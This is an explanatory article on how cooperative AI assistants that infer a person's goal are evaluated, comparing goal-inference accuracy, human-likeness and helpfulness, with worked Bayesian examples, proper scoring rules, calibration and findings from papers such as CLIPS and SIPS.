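# Human-likeness and goal-inference accuracy as tests of cooperative AI assistants

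## What do the two criteria measure, and why are there two?

A cooperative AI assistant is a program that helps a person, the *principal*, towards a goal the principal has not fully stated. Before it can help, the assistant has to estimate that goal from the principal's actions, words and situation, a task called *goal inference*. Some of these assistants are planning programs that act in small grid worlds, and others are language models that take open-ended requests. Researchers judge both kinds by two main criteria. *Goal-inference accuracy* is how well the assistant's inferences match the principal's actual goal. *Human-likeness* is how closely its inferences, and its choices of how to help, match those that people make on the same problems.

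People are rather good at guessing what others want, so the two criteria often agree. A small example shows where they differ.

A person walks towards a locked door and says, "Can you pass me the red key?" Three red keys are in view. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant called CLIPS and tested it on puzzles like this in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. In their grid world, the person wants one of four coloured gems, many of the gems are behind locked doors, and each key opens only doors of its own colour. The request fits all three red keys, but the person's direction suggests which gems they might want, and one of the keys is the most useful for reaching those gems. A program that took the words literally might pick up either of the other two.

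### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalized this situation as what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world. At the start, a random draw fixes the world's initial state and a parameter, θ, which represents what the human values. The human observes θ, but the robot knows only how likely each possible θ was before the draw. At every step, both see the current state and act, then see each other's action and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Because they share a reward, the robot has no interests that could conflict with the human's, and it lacks only knowledge of θ.

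Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some best pair of strategies for the two players depends only on the current state and the robot's *posterior*, the probability it gives to each possible θ after the evidence so far. The robot therefore needs no other record of what it has seen. Once the posterior is right, only planning remains, which is a large part of why tests of assistants focus on the posterior.

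The game also changes how one should read the principal's behaviour, because the principal now has a reason to teach. In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values a paperclip at θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple at 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A human with θ = 0.52 only slightly prefers paperclips, but working alone would make two of them, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that starts with all values of θ equally likely, and assumes the choice simply shows which item the human prefers, would then estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the human. If the human instead gives up 0.04 by making one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

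*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern in larger versions of the game. The human teaches, the robot interprets the behaviour as teaching, and the human ends up better off. An assistant therefore needs a theory of how its principal behaves, including whether the principal is trying to teach the assistant.

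CLIPS plays a variant in which the unknown is a goal (a set of end states, such as holding the yellow gem) and the principal can speak. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fix a model of how people plan and talk, and the assistant reasons from that model. They don't solve the game exactly because doing so is intractable in general and may require assuming that people have more game-theoretic skill than they do.

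### Inverse planning

The usual model comes from cognitive science. Planning starts with a goal and works out actions; *inverse planning*, in the phrase of Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, starts with the actions and works back to the goal. The step backwards is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has moved. The middle term is the likelihood, the chance that someone with that goal would do what the person just did. Multiplying the two for every goal and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior.

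The likelihood is where planning comes in. A perfectly rational person would always take the cheapest route, so a single detour would rule a goal out for good, which is far too strict for real people. Most models soften this with the Boltzmann rule, also known as softmax:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of reaching the goal by way of that action)

More efficient plans are exponentially more likely, but less efficient ones remain possible. The parameter β sets how rational the person is. When β = 0, every action is equally likely, so behaviour gives no information about the person's goal. As β grows, the person becomes more likely to follow the most efficient plan.

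Suppose the principal can step left or right and wants either the yellow gem or the blue one, with a prior of 0.5 each. The cost of stepping left is 1.39 units lower than that of stepping right if the principal wants the yellow gem, and 1.39 units higher if they want the blue one. With β = 1, a principal who wants the yellow gem is exp(1.39), or about four, times as likely to step left as right. The probability of a left step is therefore 0.8 if they want the yellow gem and 0.2 if they want the blue one. The principal steps left and then asks for the red key. They would make that request with probability 0.6 if they wanted the yellow gem and 0.3 if they wanted the blue one.

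| Goal | Prior | Left step | "The red key" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| Blue gem | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The step alone would have given yellow a probability of 0.8 and the words alone 0.67, so together they are stronger evidence for yellow than either is alone. Multiplying their likelihoods assumes that, for a given goal, the choice of words doesn't depend on the step. The result also depends on β. Doubling β raises the posterior for yellow to 0.97, and setting it to zero leaves the words as the only evidence.

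An assistant can act before it settles on a goal. CLIPS picks the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over its posterior over goals. Suppose one red key leaves the principal 4 steps of work if the goal is yellow and 12 if it is blue, while another leaves 6 either way. If the probability of yellow is 0.89, the first key leaves 4.9 steps on average and is the better choice. If the probability is 0.67, the first key leaves 6.7 and the second is better. Yellow is the best guess in both cases, so a test of best guesses alone would not detect the difference.

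Goal inference can go wrong in an easily overlooked way that is specific to assistants, because they are part of the scene they interpret. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if an assistant treats its own inaction as part of the principal's plan, it can conclude that the principal wants something that needs no help. CLIPS therefore updates on the principal's actions but not on its own.

Second, the Boltzmann rule treats every departure from the optimal plan as noise, although people depart from it in predictable ways. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who always walks to the grocery through a park to the north, even though a route that starts east is just as quick. If this person sets off east one morning, a recogniser that assumes near-optimal walking assigns equal probability to the grocery and the workplace, while anyone who knows the habit would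 guess the workplace. Elhadad and colleagues train one model of behaviour per goal on examples of how the agent actually moves. In simulated tasks with such biases, their recognisers were nearly perfect, while a standard one that assumes optimal behaviour stayed close to chance. A stranger who didn't know the person's habit would presumably also think the two destinations equally likely, so a recogniser can be wrong about the goal and still be quite human-like.

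### Three standards

The assistant in the worked example gives the yellow gem 0.89. Whether that is a good answer depends on what one holds it against.

Accuracy measures how well the assistant's inference matches the principal's true goal. The assistant did well if the principal wanted the yellow gem, to which it gave a probability of 0.89, and badly if the principal wanted the blue gem, to which it gave only 0.11. Measuring accuracy requires knowing the true goal, which the researcher has chosen beforehand in most experiments. A single case proves little, since an assistant that is right to be 89% confident will still favor the wrong gem about one time in nine.

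Human-likeness measures how closely the assistant's answers match those of people who see the same scene. These people see the principal's walk and request, then say how likely each gem is to be the goal and which key they would fetch. If the assistant gives yellow a probability of about 0.9 and people's answers average about the same, the assistant resembles them on this problem, even if the principal wanted a different gem.

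*Helpfulness* measures how much the assistant's actions improve the outcome for the principal or reduce the effort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report it separately from the other two measures, and some of their puzzles show why. In one, the principal asks for a yellow key while going to pick up a red one. Three gems could still be the goal, but the same yellow key works for all of them, so the assistant can help well without knowing which gem the principal wants. In another, the principal asks for "the red door" to be opened when there are two. One of them leads to both of the gems that remain possible, so the assistant can open that door without knowing which gem is the goal. An assistant may also be certain of the goal, and correct, but plan so badly that it hinders the principal.

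*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human-level systems from human-like ones. A *human-level* system matches or exceeds people's accuracy on a task. A *human-like* system resembles people in its pattern of answers, including the errors they make, how unsure they are, and how much they disagree with one another. A program can be human-level without being human-like if it solves mathematics problems as reliably as people but by methods no person would use. A program whose errors and uncertainty resemble people's may be human-like even if it is less accurate than they are.

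Human-likeness, as the term is used here, concerns only behaviour. A system that makes human-like judgements counts even if its inner workings don't resemble anything in a brain. The term does not refer to a friendly manner or to passing for a person in conversation. An assistant that never speaks can be human-like in this sense if it fetches the key that most people would have fetched.

Ying and colleagues also explain when each kind of standard is appropriate. For judgements with no correct answer, such as whether a joke is funny, they argue that the only sensible comparison is with the spread of human responses. Theorem proving has correct answers, and copying people's mistakes may do harm. Goal inference falls between the two. The principal knows the correct answer, but the evidence available to an observer often doesn't settle it, and how much to believe on partial evidence is a matter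 of judgement, even for sensible observers. That is a reason to keep both criteria, although which should take priority when they conflict is still disputed.

### Where the two tests come from

There is a historical reason too. The tests grew up in different fields, for different purposes.

The accuracy criterion comes from *goal recognition*, a branch of AI planning. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner used ordinary planning software to compute how likely the observed actions are under each candidate goal. For each goal, their method finds the most efficient plan that includes those actions and the most efficient plan that does not, then uses a Boltzmann rule to convert the difference in efficiency into a likelihood. The likelihood is high if reaching the goal without those actions would have been much less efficient. Their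 earlier version assumed perfectly rational agents, so one inefficient move could eliminate the agent's real goal.

To test the method, the researchers chose a goal, generated a plan for it, showed the recogniser a fraction of the plan, and checked whether it ranked the hidden goal among the most likely. In one set of problems, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When the recogniser saw a tenth of the actions and used an optimal planner, the hidden word was always among those ranked most likely, but on average six words tied for that rank. When it saw every action, the average fell to 1.13. The test has kept this form. Elhadad and colleagues still define the problem by a finite list of candidate goals and score it as a classification task. The test needs no human judgement because the researchers already know the correct goal.

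The human-likeness criterion comes from researchers who wanted to explain human judgement. Baker and colleagues noted that earlier models that assumed rationality had never been compared with people's judgements. *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) had made a start by fitting such a model to adult observers' predictions. In their first 2009 experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. When each animation paused partway, the participants picked the most likely goal and rated the others relative to it. The researchers then correlated the average ratings with the posteriors of several models.

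A model in which the dot has one fixed goal reached a correlation of 0.82 with people's ratings, and one in which the goal can occasionally change reached 0.97. But a crude rule that looked only at the latest move reached 0.96, which makes the 0.97 less impressive. All the models gave much the same answers on most of the mazes and differed only on a few that the researchers had designed to separate them. For example, when the dot had walked around a wall and ignored a gap in it, people remembered this and rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, while the crude rule rated them about equally likely.

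Another kind of evidence also suggests that inverse planning captures something about human observers. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) searched for animations that would push the model's posterior towards a chosen conclusion, such as that one character is helping another. In one study, viewers of these animations were nine times more likely to read the relationship between two characters correctly than when the characters simply pursued their goals efficiently. This result would be unlikely if the model did not reflect how people judge such scenes.

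This holds even when the human observers are wrong. In one of the 2009 mazes, the researchers generated a path to A that ran through the gap in the wall, which was the efficient way to B. Until the dot cleared the wall, people rated B the most likely goal and A about half as likely. They were wrong about the goal, but their inference was quite reasonable given the route. At that moment, a recogniser that favoured A would have scored higher on accuracy but lower on human-likeness than one that favoured B.

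The parameter β should also reflect something different under each criterion. For accuracy, it should reflect how erratic the principal is, and for human-likeness, how erratic onlookers think the principal is. In their second experiment, Baker and colleagues reused the paths from the first and asked people to judge what the dot had been aiming for at an earlier moment. The best-fitting β for their leading model dropped from 2.0 to 0.5, even though the dots moved as before. The instructions now mentioned that nobody was sure how the creatures decided where to go, and the task was probably harder, so people drew weaker conclusions from the same movements. A designer who takes β from data like these is fitting the assistant to onlookers' expectations, which may not match how the principal behaves.

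## How is the accuracy of a goal inference scored?

Scoring is simplest in the usual kind of test, where the experimenter lists the possible goals and knows the true one. Each problem has one right answer, and the assistant's inference gives a posterior probability for each listed goal. The experimenter then has to combine the results from many problems into a single score, and the usual ways of doing so can rank the same two assistants in opposite orders. Goals that people state in their own words need other scoring methods.

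Write pᵢ(g) for the probability the assistant gives to goal g on problem i, gᵢ* for the true goal of that problem, and N for the number of problems. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of problems on which the true goal has the highest probability. Three other common scores use the probabilities themselves:

Mean probability on the true goal = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ(gᵢ*)

Log loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ(gᵢ*)

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_g (pᵢ(g) − yᵢ(g))²

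In the Brier score, yᵢ(g) is 1 for the true goal and 0 for every other goal. Higher scores are better for top-1 accuracy and mean probability, while lower scores are better for log loss and the Brier score, both of which would be 0 for a perfect assistant.

Scoring conventions vary between papers. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on classifiers, uses the Brier formula above and notes that, with only two possible answers, it gives twice the value of the version that counts just one of them. The treatment of ties also affects the score. Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser scored perfectly after a tenth of the actions only because a tie for first place counted as a success, and it would have done far worse if it had had to name one word.

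Suppose two assistants each face four problems with three possible goals, and each picks the right goal three times. The cautious assistant always gives its top goal a probability of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. The bold one always gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The table adds two more assistants for comparison. One is also right three times but gives its top goal 0.75, and the other ignores the evidence and gives every goal a third.

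| Assistant | Top-1 | Mean probability | Log loss | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (0.6) | 75% | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Bold (0.98) | 75% | 0.74 | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| Matched (0.75) | 75% | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Ignores the evidence | 33% by chance | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.67 |

The first three assistants have the same top-1 accuracy. The bold assistant is well ahead on mean probability, but a single miss, where it gave the true goal a probability of 0.01, puts it behind the cautious one on log loss and the Brier score. The bold assistant's log loss is only 0.02 for each hit but 4.61 for the miss, compared with 0.51 and 1.61 for the cautious one.

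Log loss penalises that miss more heavily than the Brier score does. Compared with ignoring the evidence, the bold assistant did worse on log loss but much better on the Brier score. If it had given its favourite a probability of 1, one miss would have made its log loss infinite and its Brier score 0.50.

### Why mean probability rewards overconfidence

Suppose an assistant believes that the three goals have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and these beliefs are well calibrated. If it reports them unchanged, the expected probability it places on the true goal is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. If it instead reports certainty in the most likely goal, the expected probability is 0.6. In general, for beliefs q and a report p, the expected value is Σ q(g)p(g). This is an average of the beliefs weighted by the report, so it is highest when the report puts all the probability on the most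 likely goal.

The other two scores work differently. The expected Brier score is

Σ (p(g) − q(g))² + 1 − Σ q(g)²

and the expected log loss is

Σ q(g) ln(q(g)/p(g)) − Σ q(g) ln q(g)

In each formula, everything after the first sum depends only on the beliefs, so the report affects only the first sum. That sum is zero when the report equals the beliefs and positive otherwise. In the example, an honest report has an expected Brier score of 0.56, compared with 0.80 for a report that claims certainty. The expected log loss is 0.95 for the honest report and infinite for the certain one.

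Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score *proper* if reporting one's true beliefs is a best strategy, and *strictly proper* if it is the only best strategy. Log loss and the Brier score are strictly proper. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, show that mean probability is improper for yes-or-no events. Forecasters get the best expected score by rounding every probability to 0 or 1, and if they all do this, the score becomes the error rate. Top-1 accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasters who exaggerate their probabilities get the same score as if they had reported them honestly, as long as the top choice stays the same.

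A developer may try several values of β, the rationality parameter, and keep the one with the best score. If that score is mean probability, the developer may well end up with an overconfident assistant, and the assistant uses its probabilities to choose what to do. In the earlier example with two red keys, the key that suits the yellow gem is the better choice only when yellow has a probability above 0.75. If yellow's probability should be 0.67 but the assistant computes 0.9, it fetches the wrong key.

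Mean probability remains popular and was used in the tests of CLIPS. It is easy to read, and one bad miss can't make it infinite. It is most informative beside top-1 accuracy, as in the tests of a program called SIPS in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020). SIPS assumes that people plan a little way ahead, act, and then plan again. The researchers compared it with an older method that works out the best behaviour for each goal and adds Boltzmann noise. One version of the older method had an unrealistic advantage because it had access to the test paths in advance. The figures below are from three quarters of the way along each path.

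| Domain | Goals | SIPS: mean probability | SIPS: top-1 | Older method: mean probability | Older method: top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Block Words | 5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

In three of the four domains, SIPS scores higher than the older method on mean probability but lower on top-1 accuracy. In the fourth, a taxi world, the older method scores higher on both. In Intrusion Detection, the older method always ranked the true goal first but gave it only about half of the probability. SIPS was nearly certain when it was right, but it was wrong about one time in eight.

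These two columns don't show which posterior was better, because that depends on how much probability SIPS gave the true goal when it was wrong. If the older method gave the true goal a probability of 0.53 every time, its log loss was 0.63. Even with no loss on the problems it got right, SIPS would have a higher log loss than that if it gave the true goal a probability below about 0.008 on the problems it got wrong. This could easily happen, because SIPS represents its posterior by a limited number of weighted samples, ten per goal in these tests, and it can drop a goal altogether when it loses all of that goal's samples. If the dropped goal is the true one, the log loss is infinite. Researchers often avoid this by setting a minimum probability, but the log loss then depends on the minimum they chose. *RCProb* reports the Brier score alongside log loss partly because the Brier score needs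 no such adjustment.

### Calibration

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often things happen. Of the cases to which an assistant gives 0.8, about 80% should turn out to be true. To check this, evaluators group the cases by stated probability and compare each group's average stated probability with the share that came true. The cautious assistant in the example said 0.6 and was right 75% of the time, so it is underconfident by 0.15. The bold one is overconfident by 0.23.

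Four problems are far too few to judge whether the assistant is overconfident, though. If 0.98 were its true chance of being right on each problem, it would still miss at least one of the four about 8% of the time. Checking high confidence takes many problems because misses should be rare when the confidence is justified.

An assistant can be well calibrated without being informative. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) notes that a forecaster that always states the overall frequency of an event can be perfectly calibrated yet provide no useful information. For example, if three gems are the goal equally often, an assistant that always gives each a probability of one third is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the goal.

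Strictly proper scores combine the two qualities, but *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) separates them by splitting the expected loss into a *calibration error* and a *refinement error*. The refinement error is the loss that would remain if each stated probability were replaced with the actual frequency that corresponds to it. In the example, a favourite is right 75% of the time, and symmetry suggests splitting the other 25% evenly between the remaining goals. This gives both the cautious and the bold assistant a refinement error of 0.41 on the Brier scale. Calibration error adds 0.03 for the cautious assistant and 0.08 for the bold one, for totals of 0.44 and 0.49. The two assistants are equally good at telling goals apart and differ only in how they state their confidence.

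Calibration error is usually the easier of the two to repair. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) reports that modern deep classifiers are systematically overconfident and that *temperature scaling*, a correction with one adjustable number, helps substantially. It is equivalent to raising every probability to the same power and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With a power of 0.39, the bold assistant's 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The most probable goal in each problem stays the same, so top-1 accuracy is unchanged, but log loss falls from 1.17 to 0.74. The developer has to choose the power using problems not used for scoring, or the improvement will look bigger than it is.

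Such a correction cannot supply evidence that the assistant never used. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) notes that calibration is relative to the information a predictor uses. In the earlier example, the principal steps left or right and may ask for the red key. An assistant that only listens should give the yellow gem a probability of 0.67 when it hears the request. One that also watches should give it 0.89 if the principal stepped left and 0.33 if they stepped right. Both assistants are perfectly calibrated, but the second has more information about the principal's goal.

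### The ceiling set by ambiguity

Even an assistant that reasons perfectly from all the evidence will often be unsure, because the same behaviour can fit more than one goal. An *ideal observer* is an imaginary assistant that knows exactly how the principal chooses goals, moves and speaks, and applies Bayes' rule without error. Its expected score is the best anyone can expect on the same problems.

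When an ideal observer has posterior q, the goal it ranks most likely is the true one with probability max q(g). Its expected probability on the true goal is Σ q(g)², its expected Brier score is 1 − Σ q(g)², and its expected log loss is the entropy of q, −Σ q(g) ln q(g). For example, a posterior of 0.89 for yellow and 0.11 for blue gives an expected top-1 accuracy of 89%, a mean probability of 0.80, a Brier score of 0.20 and a log loss of 0.35. Even an ideal observer should not be expected to reach a mean probability of 1 in this case. Reporting certainty in yellow would raise the expected mean probability to 0.89, but it would misreport the observer's beliefs, which proper scores penalise.

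The ceiling for a whole test is the average of these values over every pattern of evidence that could occur, weighted by how often each pattern occurs. The gem example has four patterns, because the principal steps left or right and either asks for the red key or doesn't.

| Step | Asks for the red key? | How often | Probability of yellow | Best expected top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Yes | 27% | 0.89 | 89% |
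| Left | No | 23% | 0.70 | 70% |
| Right | Yes | 18% | 0.33 | 67% |
| Right | No | 32% | 0.13 | 88% |

The average in the last column is 80%. An ideal observer that saw only the step would also reach 80%, because the words never change which gem is more likely. They do change how confident the observer should be, and including them lowers the best expected log loss from 0.50 to 0.47 and the best expected Brier score from 0.32 to 0.30. A test that reported only top-1 accuracy would not show this benefit of listening to the principal.

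The ceiling also depends on which problems are in the test. Using the same reasoning, the ideal observer is right 88% of the time if the test includes only the cases in the first and last rows, where step and words agree, and 68% of the time if it includes only those in the two middle rows.

Problems that the experimenter has built to mislead are harder still. If every principal in a test wanted the blue gem but happened to step left and ask for the red key, the ideal observer would get every one of them wrong. Its log loss would be 2.2, about three times that of giving each gem a probability of one half. The ideal observer's expected scores hold only if goals occur in the test as often as its prior assumes and people behave as its model predicts. Misleading problems are very useful for telling models apart, as Baker and colleagues' mazes showed, but averages over them don't estimate how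 often an assistant would be right in ordinary use.

A method's score also depends on how many candidate goals the experimenter lists. Elhadad and colleagues tested their recognisers on simulated agents that made needless turns, with two, four or six candidate goals. They used F1, which combines precision (the share of cases labelled with a goal that really had it) and recall (the share of cases with that goal that the recogniser found). Log loss and the Brier score don't apply because the recognisers output a similarity score for each goal rather than a probability. After a tenth of the path, the simplest version had an F1 of 0.80 with two goals, 0.59 with four and 0.42 with six. Each figure is an average over ten tasks, and results varied a lot between tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.31 in the two-goal case.

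For reasons like these, Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only on exactly the same set of situations. Otherwise a good score may just mean that the situations were easy to predict. Weather forecasters partly correct for this with a *skill score*:

(score − reference score) / (best possible score − reference score)

The skill score is 0 for an assistant no better than the reference and 1 for the best possible. Forecasters usually define the best possible score as that of perfect foresight, but using the ideal observer's score instead takes ambiguity into account. However, Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

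Calculating the ceiling on accuracy requires knowing how the principal behaves. In a simulation, the experimenter wrote the rules for that behaviour and can calculate the ceiling exactly or approximately. Nobody knows the rules real people follow, so any ceiling for them is an estimate that depends on a model of their behaviour. This ceiling differs from the noise ceiling, which is a limit on agreement with human judgements.

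### Accuracy over time

Researchers usually stop each path at several points and score the posterior over goals at each, because an assistant that identifies the goal earlier can help with more of the task. In a twelve-step errand, an assistant that settles on the right goal after three steps can help with the other nine, while one that settles on it after eleven can help only with the last. Scoring only at the end would give both 100%.

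The accuracy curves of two methods can cross. In the taxi world, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared SIPS with a version of the older method that had no advance access to the paths. A quarter of the way along, SIPS ranked the true goal as most likely 53% of the time and the older method did so 33% of the time, which is chance with three goals. At the halfway point, SIPS was at 56% and the older method at 42%. At three quarters, the older method was ahead, with 92% to 67% for SIPS. Averaged over the three points, SIPS scored 59% and the older method 56%, so the choice between them depends on when help would be useful.

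*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller curve, based on simulated pedestrians on a map with 24 possible destinations, four in each of six categories such as food, study and exercise. Each pedestrian has fixed tastes and may wrongly believe that up to five destinations are closed. For each walk, the simulator draws a category according to the pedestrian's tastes, then a destination in that category that the pedestrian believes is open, and then a route close to the shortest.

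The researchers trained several neural networks to predict the destination from the part of the walk so far. Their main model also receives samples of the same walker's earlier walks. It uses these to explicitly estimate what the walker likes and which places the walker believes are open, then predicts the destination from those estimates and the current path. On 480 test walks, its top-1 accuracy was 13.9% after a tenth of the path, 36.3% at the halfway point and 58.5% after nine tenths, but fell to 55.6% at the end.

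After a tenth of the path, the model named the correct destination 13.9% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a random choice. A rule that ignores the current walk and names the place this walker has visited most often is right 12.3% of the time, so the model was getting very little from the walk itself. For walkers who were not in the training data, the model did slightly worse than this habit rule at the same point, with 11.7% against 15.4%.

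The dip in accuracy at the end is odd, since by then the walker is standing at the destination. Doering and colleagues attribute it to how the network summarises a path. The network averages over all the steps, so the last step of a long walk has little effect on the summary, and it receives no signal that the walk is over. All four networks they trained show the same dip. For comparison, they also ran a Bayesian inverse-planning program, which multiplies in the evidence from each step instead of averaging. Its accuracy rises steeply at the end, which fits their explanation.

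The Bayesian program serves as an approximate upper bound because it assumes nearly shortest routes, which are what the simulator produces. The table compares the main model with this program. The last column gives the skill score, with the habit rule as the reference and the Bayesian program as the best possible.

| Share of path seen | Main model | Bayesian program | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% | 30.2% | 1.09 |
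| 50% | 36.3% | 34.8% | 1.07 |
| 60% | 40.6% | 38.1% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 58.5% | 67.7% | 0.83 |
| 100% | 55.6% | 93.1% | 0.54 |

The values above 1 show that the bound is approximate. The Bayesian program estimates a walker's tastes from ten earlier walks and doesn't have access to the true ones, and in the middle of the path the network seems to make slightly better use of what it has learned about tastes. The network's 36% accuracy at the halfway point may be close to what the evidence allows, although it sounds poor for an assistant. Its 56% accuracy at the end is the weaker result because much better was possible, though the rising accuracy curve alone gives the opposite impression.

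The ranking of the networks is less certain than the shape of the curve. In a separate robustness check with five training runs per network, a related network that predicts directly from its raw summaries of the walks had a top-1 accuracy of 25%, against 20% for the main model. Doering and colleagues argue that the main model still has an advantage, because one can change its estimate of a walker's tastes or beliefs and see how the prediction changes.

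Measuring time as a share of the path has drawbacks. During the task, an assistant doesn't know how long the path will be, so it can't tell whether it has seen a tenth of it or half. Evidence also arrives unevenly. A principal may walk down a corridor for twenty steps without revealing anything, then reveal the goal at the first turn. One alternative is to record when the goal the assistant considers most likely becomes the correct one and stays correct from then on, which shows how much of the task remained at that point.

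### When the target is itself a distribution

Sometimes there is no single right answer even in principle. A person who wants a block in a hole doesn't need it at one exact point, since a range of positions will do. The target is then a distribution q over positions, and the usual score is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, the same sum that appeared in the expected log loss:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(g) ln(q(g)/p(g))

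The KL divergence is 0 when the inferred distribution p matches the target exactly, however spread out the target is. If the target puts all its weight on one goal, g*, then KL(target‖p) reduces to −ln p(g*), the log loss for one problem. A paper needs to state the order of the two distributions because it changes the result. With a target of 0.5 and 0.5 and an inference of 0.99 and 0.01, KL(target‖p) is 1.61 and KL(p‖target) is 0.64.

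*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used this measure to test whether the timing of a person's corrections to a robot helps to reveal the goal. The data came from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm as it placed shaped blocks in matching holes, and who could take hold of the arm whenever they thought it was going wrong. To build the target, the researchers simulated 100,000 drops of each shape and recorded which positions led to success.

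One model inferred the goal from where the person grasped the arm and which way they first pushed it, another from the timing alone, and a third from both. The third model had the lowest divergence for corrections that began within the first 90% of the robot's path. With corrections from the last 10% included as well, it did worse than the model that ignored timing. People who stepped in that late often grasped the arm close to the hole, so the position of their hand already revealed the goal.

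## How is similarity to human judgements scored?

To test whether people would make the same guesses as the assistant, which an accuracy score does not measure, researchers give people the same problems, average their judgements for each problem and correlate the averages with the assistant's outputs. The correlation depends on how the researchers asked the question, how many answers they offered, how much people disagreed and which problems they saw.

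### Asking people

The simplest method is to ask each person to pick one goal, then treat the share of people who picked a given goal as its human probability. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 short animations. In each one, two shapes move around a space with walls, objects they may be able to push, and a coloured square in every corner. Each shape has one of 36 possible goals, such as getting the blue object to the red square. After a tutorial and a quiz, 200 participants watched ten animations each, which gave 20 judges per animation. They picked a goal for each shape and judged whether the two were friendly, neutral or adversarial.

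However, the share of judges who choose a goal doesn't measure how probable they think it is. Suppose 20 judges all give a goal a probability of 0.6, and each picks the goal they find most likely. The share is then 100%, so an assistant that also gives the goal 0.6 looks underconfident. An even split between two goals is also ambiguous, because it could come from 20 undecided judges or from ten who are certain of one goal and ten who are certain of the other.

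Sliders measure belief more directly. In their study of AI benchmarks, Ying and colleagues had participants rate each answer on a slider from 0 to 100, then report their confidence in that rating on a second slider. Without the second slider, a rating of 60 for how supportive a remark is could come from someone sure that it is mildly supportive or from someone with no idea. Participants often gave intermediate ratings with high confidence, so a rating near the middle of the scale did not always mean that the participant was unsure.

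Ratings given on a separate slider for each goal needn't add up to 100, so the researcher usually divides each rating by the total. This can misrepresent what the person meant. Someone who rates three goals 90, 85 and 80 ends up at 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31, which is close to what an assistant with no evidence would report. But the person may have meant that all three goals apply. In one benchmark item, Jan, who is scared of a robber, searches the house. Most participants rated all three explanations offered for the search as highly likely.

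### Pearson's correlation and its traps

The usual score is Pearson's r. Write x for the average human probability of an option, y for the model's probability of the same option, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages over all options and problems:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear relation.

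One problem with r is that it equals 1 whenever the model's values plotted against the human values form a rising straight line, even if the values themselves differ. Suppose people give four goals probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and a model gives them 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Both sets average 0.25. The human values differ from that average by 0.45, −0.15, −0.15 and −0.15, and the model's values differ by exactly a third as much, so r is 1. Yet people think the first goal is more likely than not, while the model gives it a probability below 0.5. An assistant that helps only when some goal's probability passes 0.5 would help if it used the human values but wait if it used the model's.

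The same thing happens in real data. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to rate how strongly properties such as pleasantness apply to a word, on a scale from 0 to 6, and compared the models' average with ratings from people. For words shown without a surrounding sentence, Pearson's r was 0.73, but the models' ratings averaged 2.18 and the people's 3.23. The mean squared error was 2.59, and this 1.05 shortfall accounts for about 1.1 of it. Adding 1.05 to every model rating would remove the shortfall but leave r unchanged.

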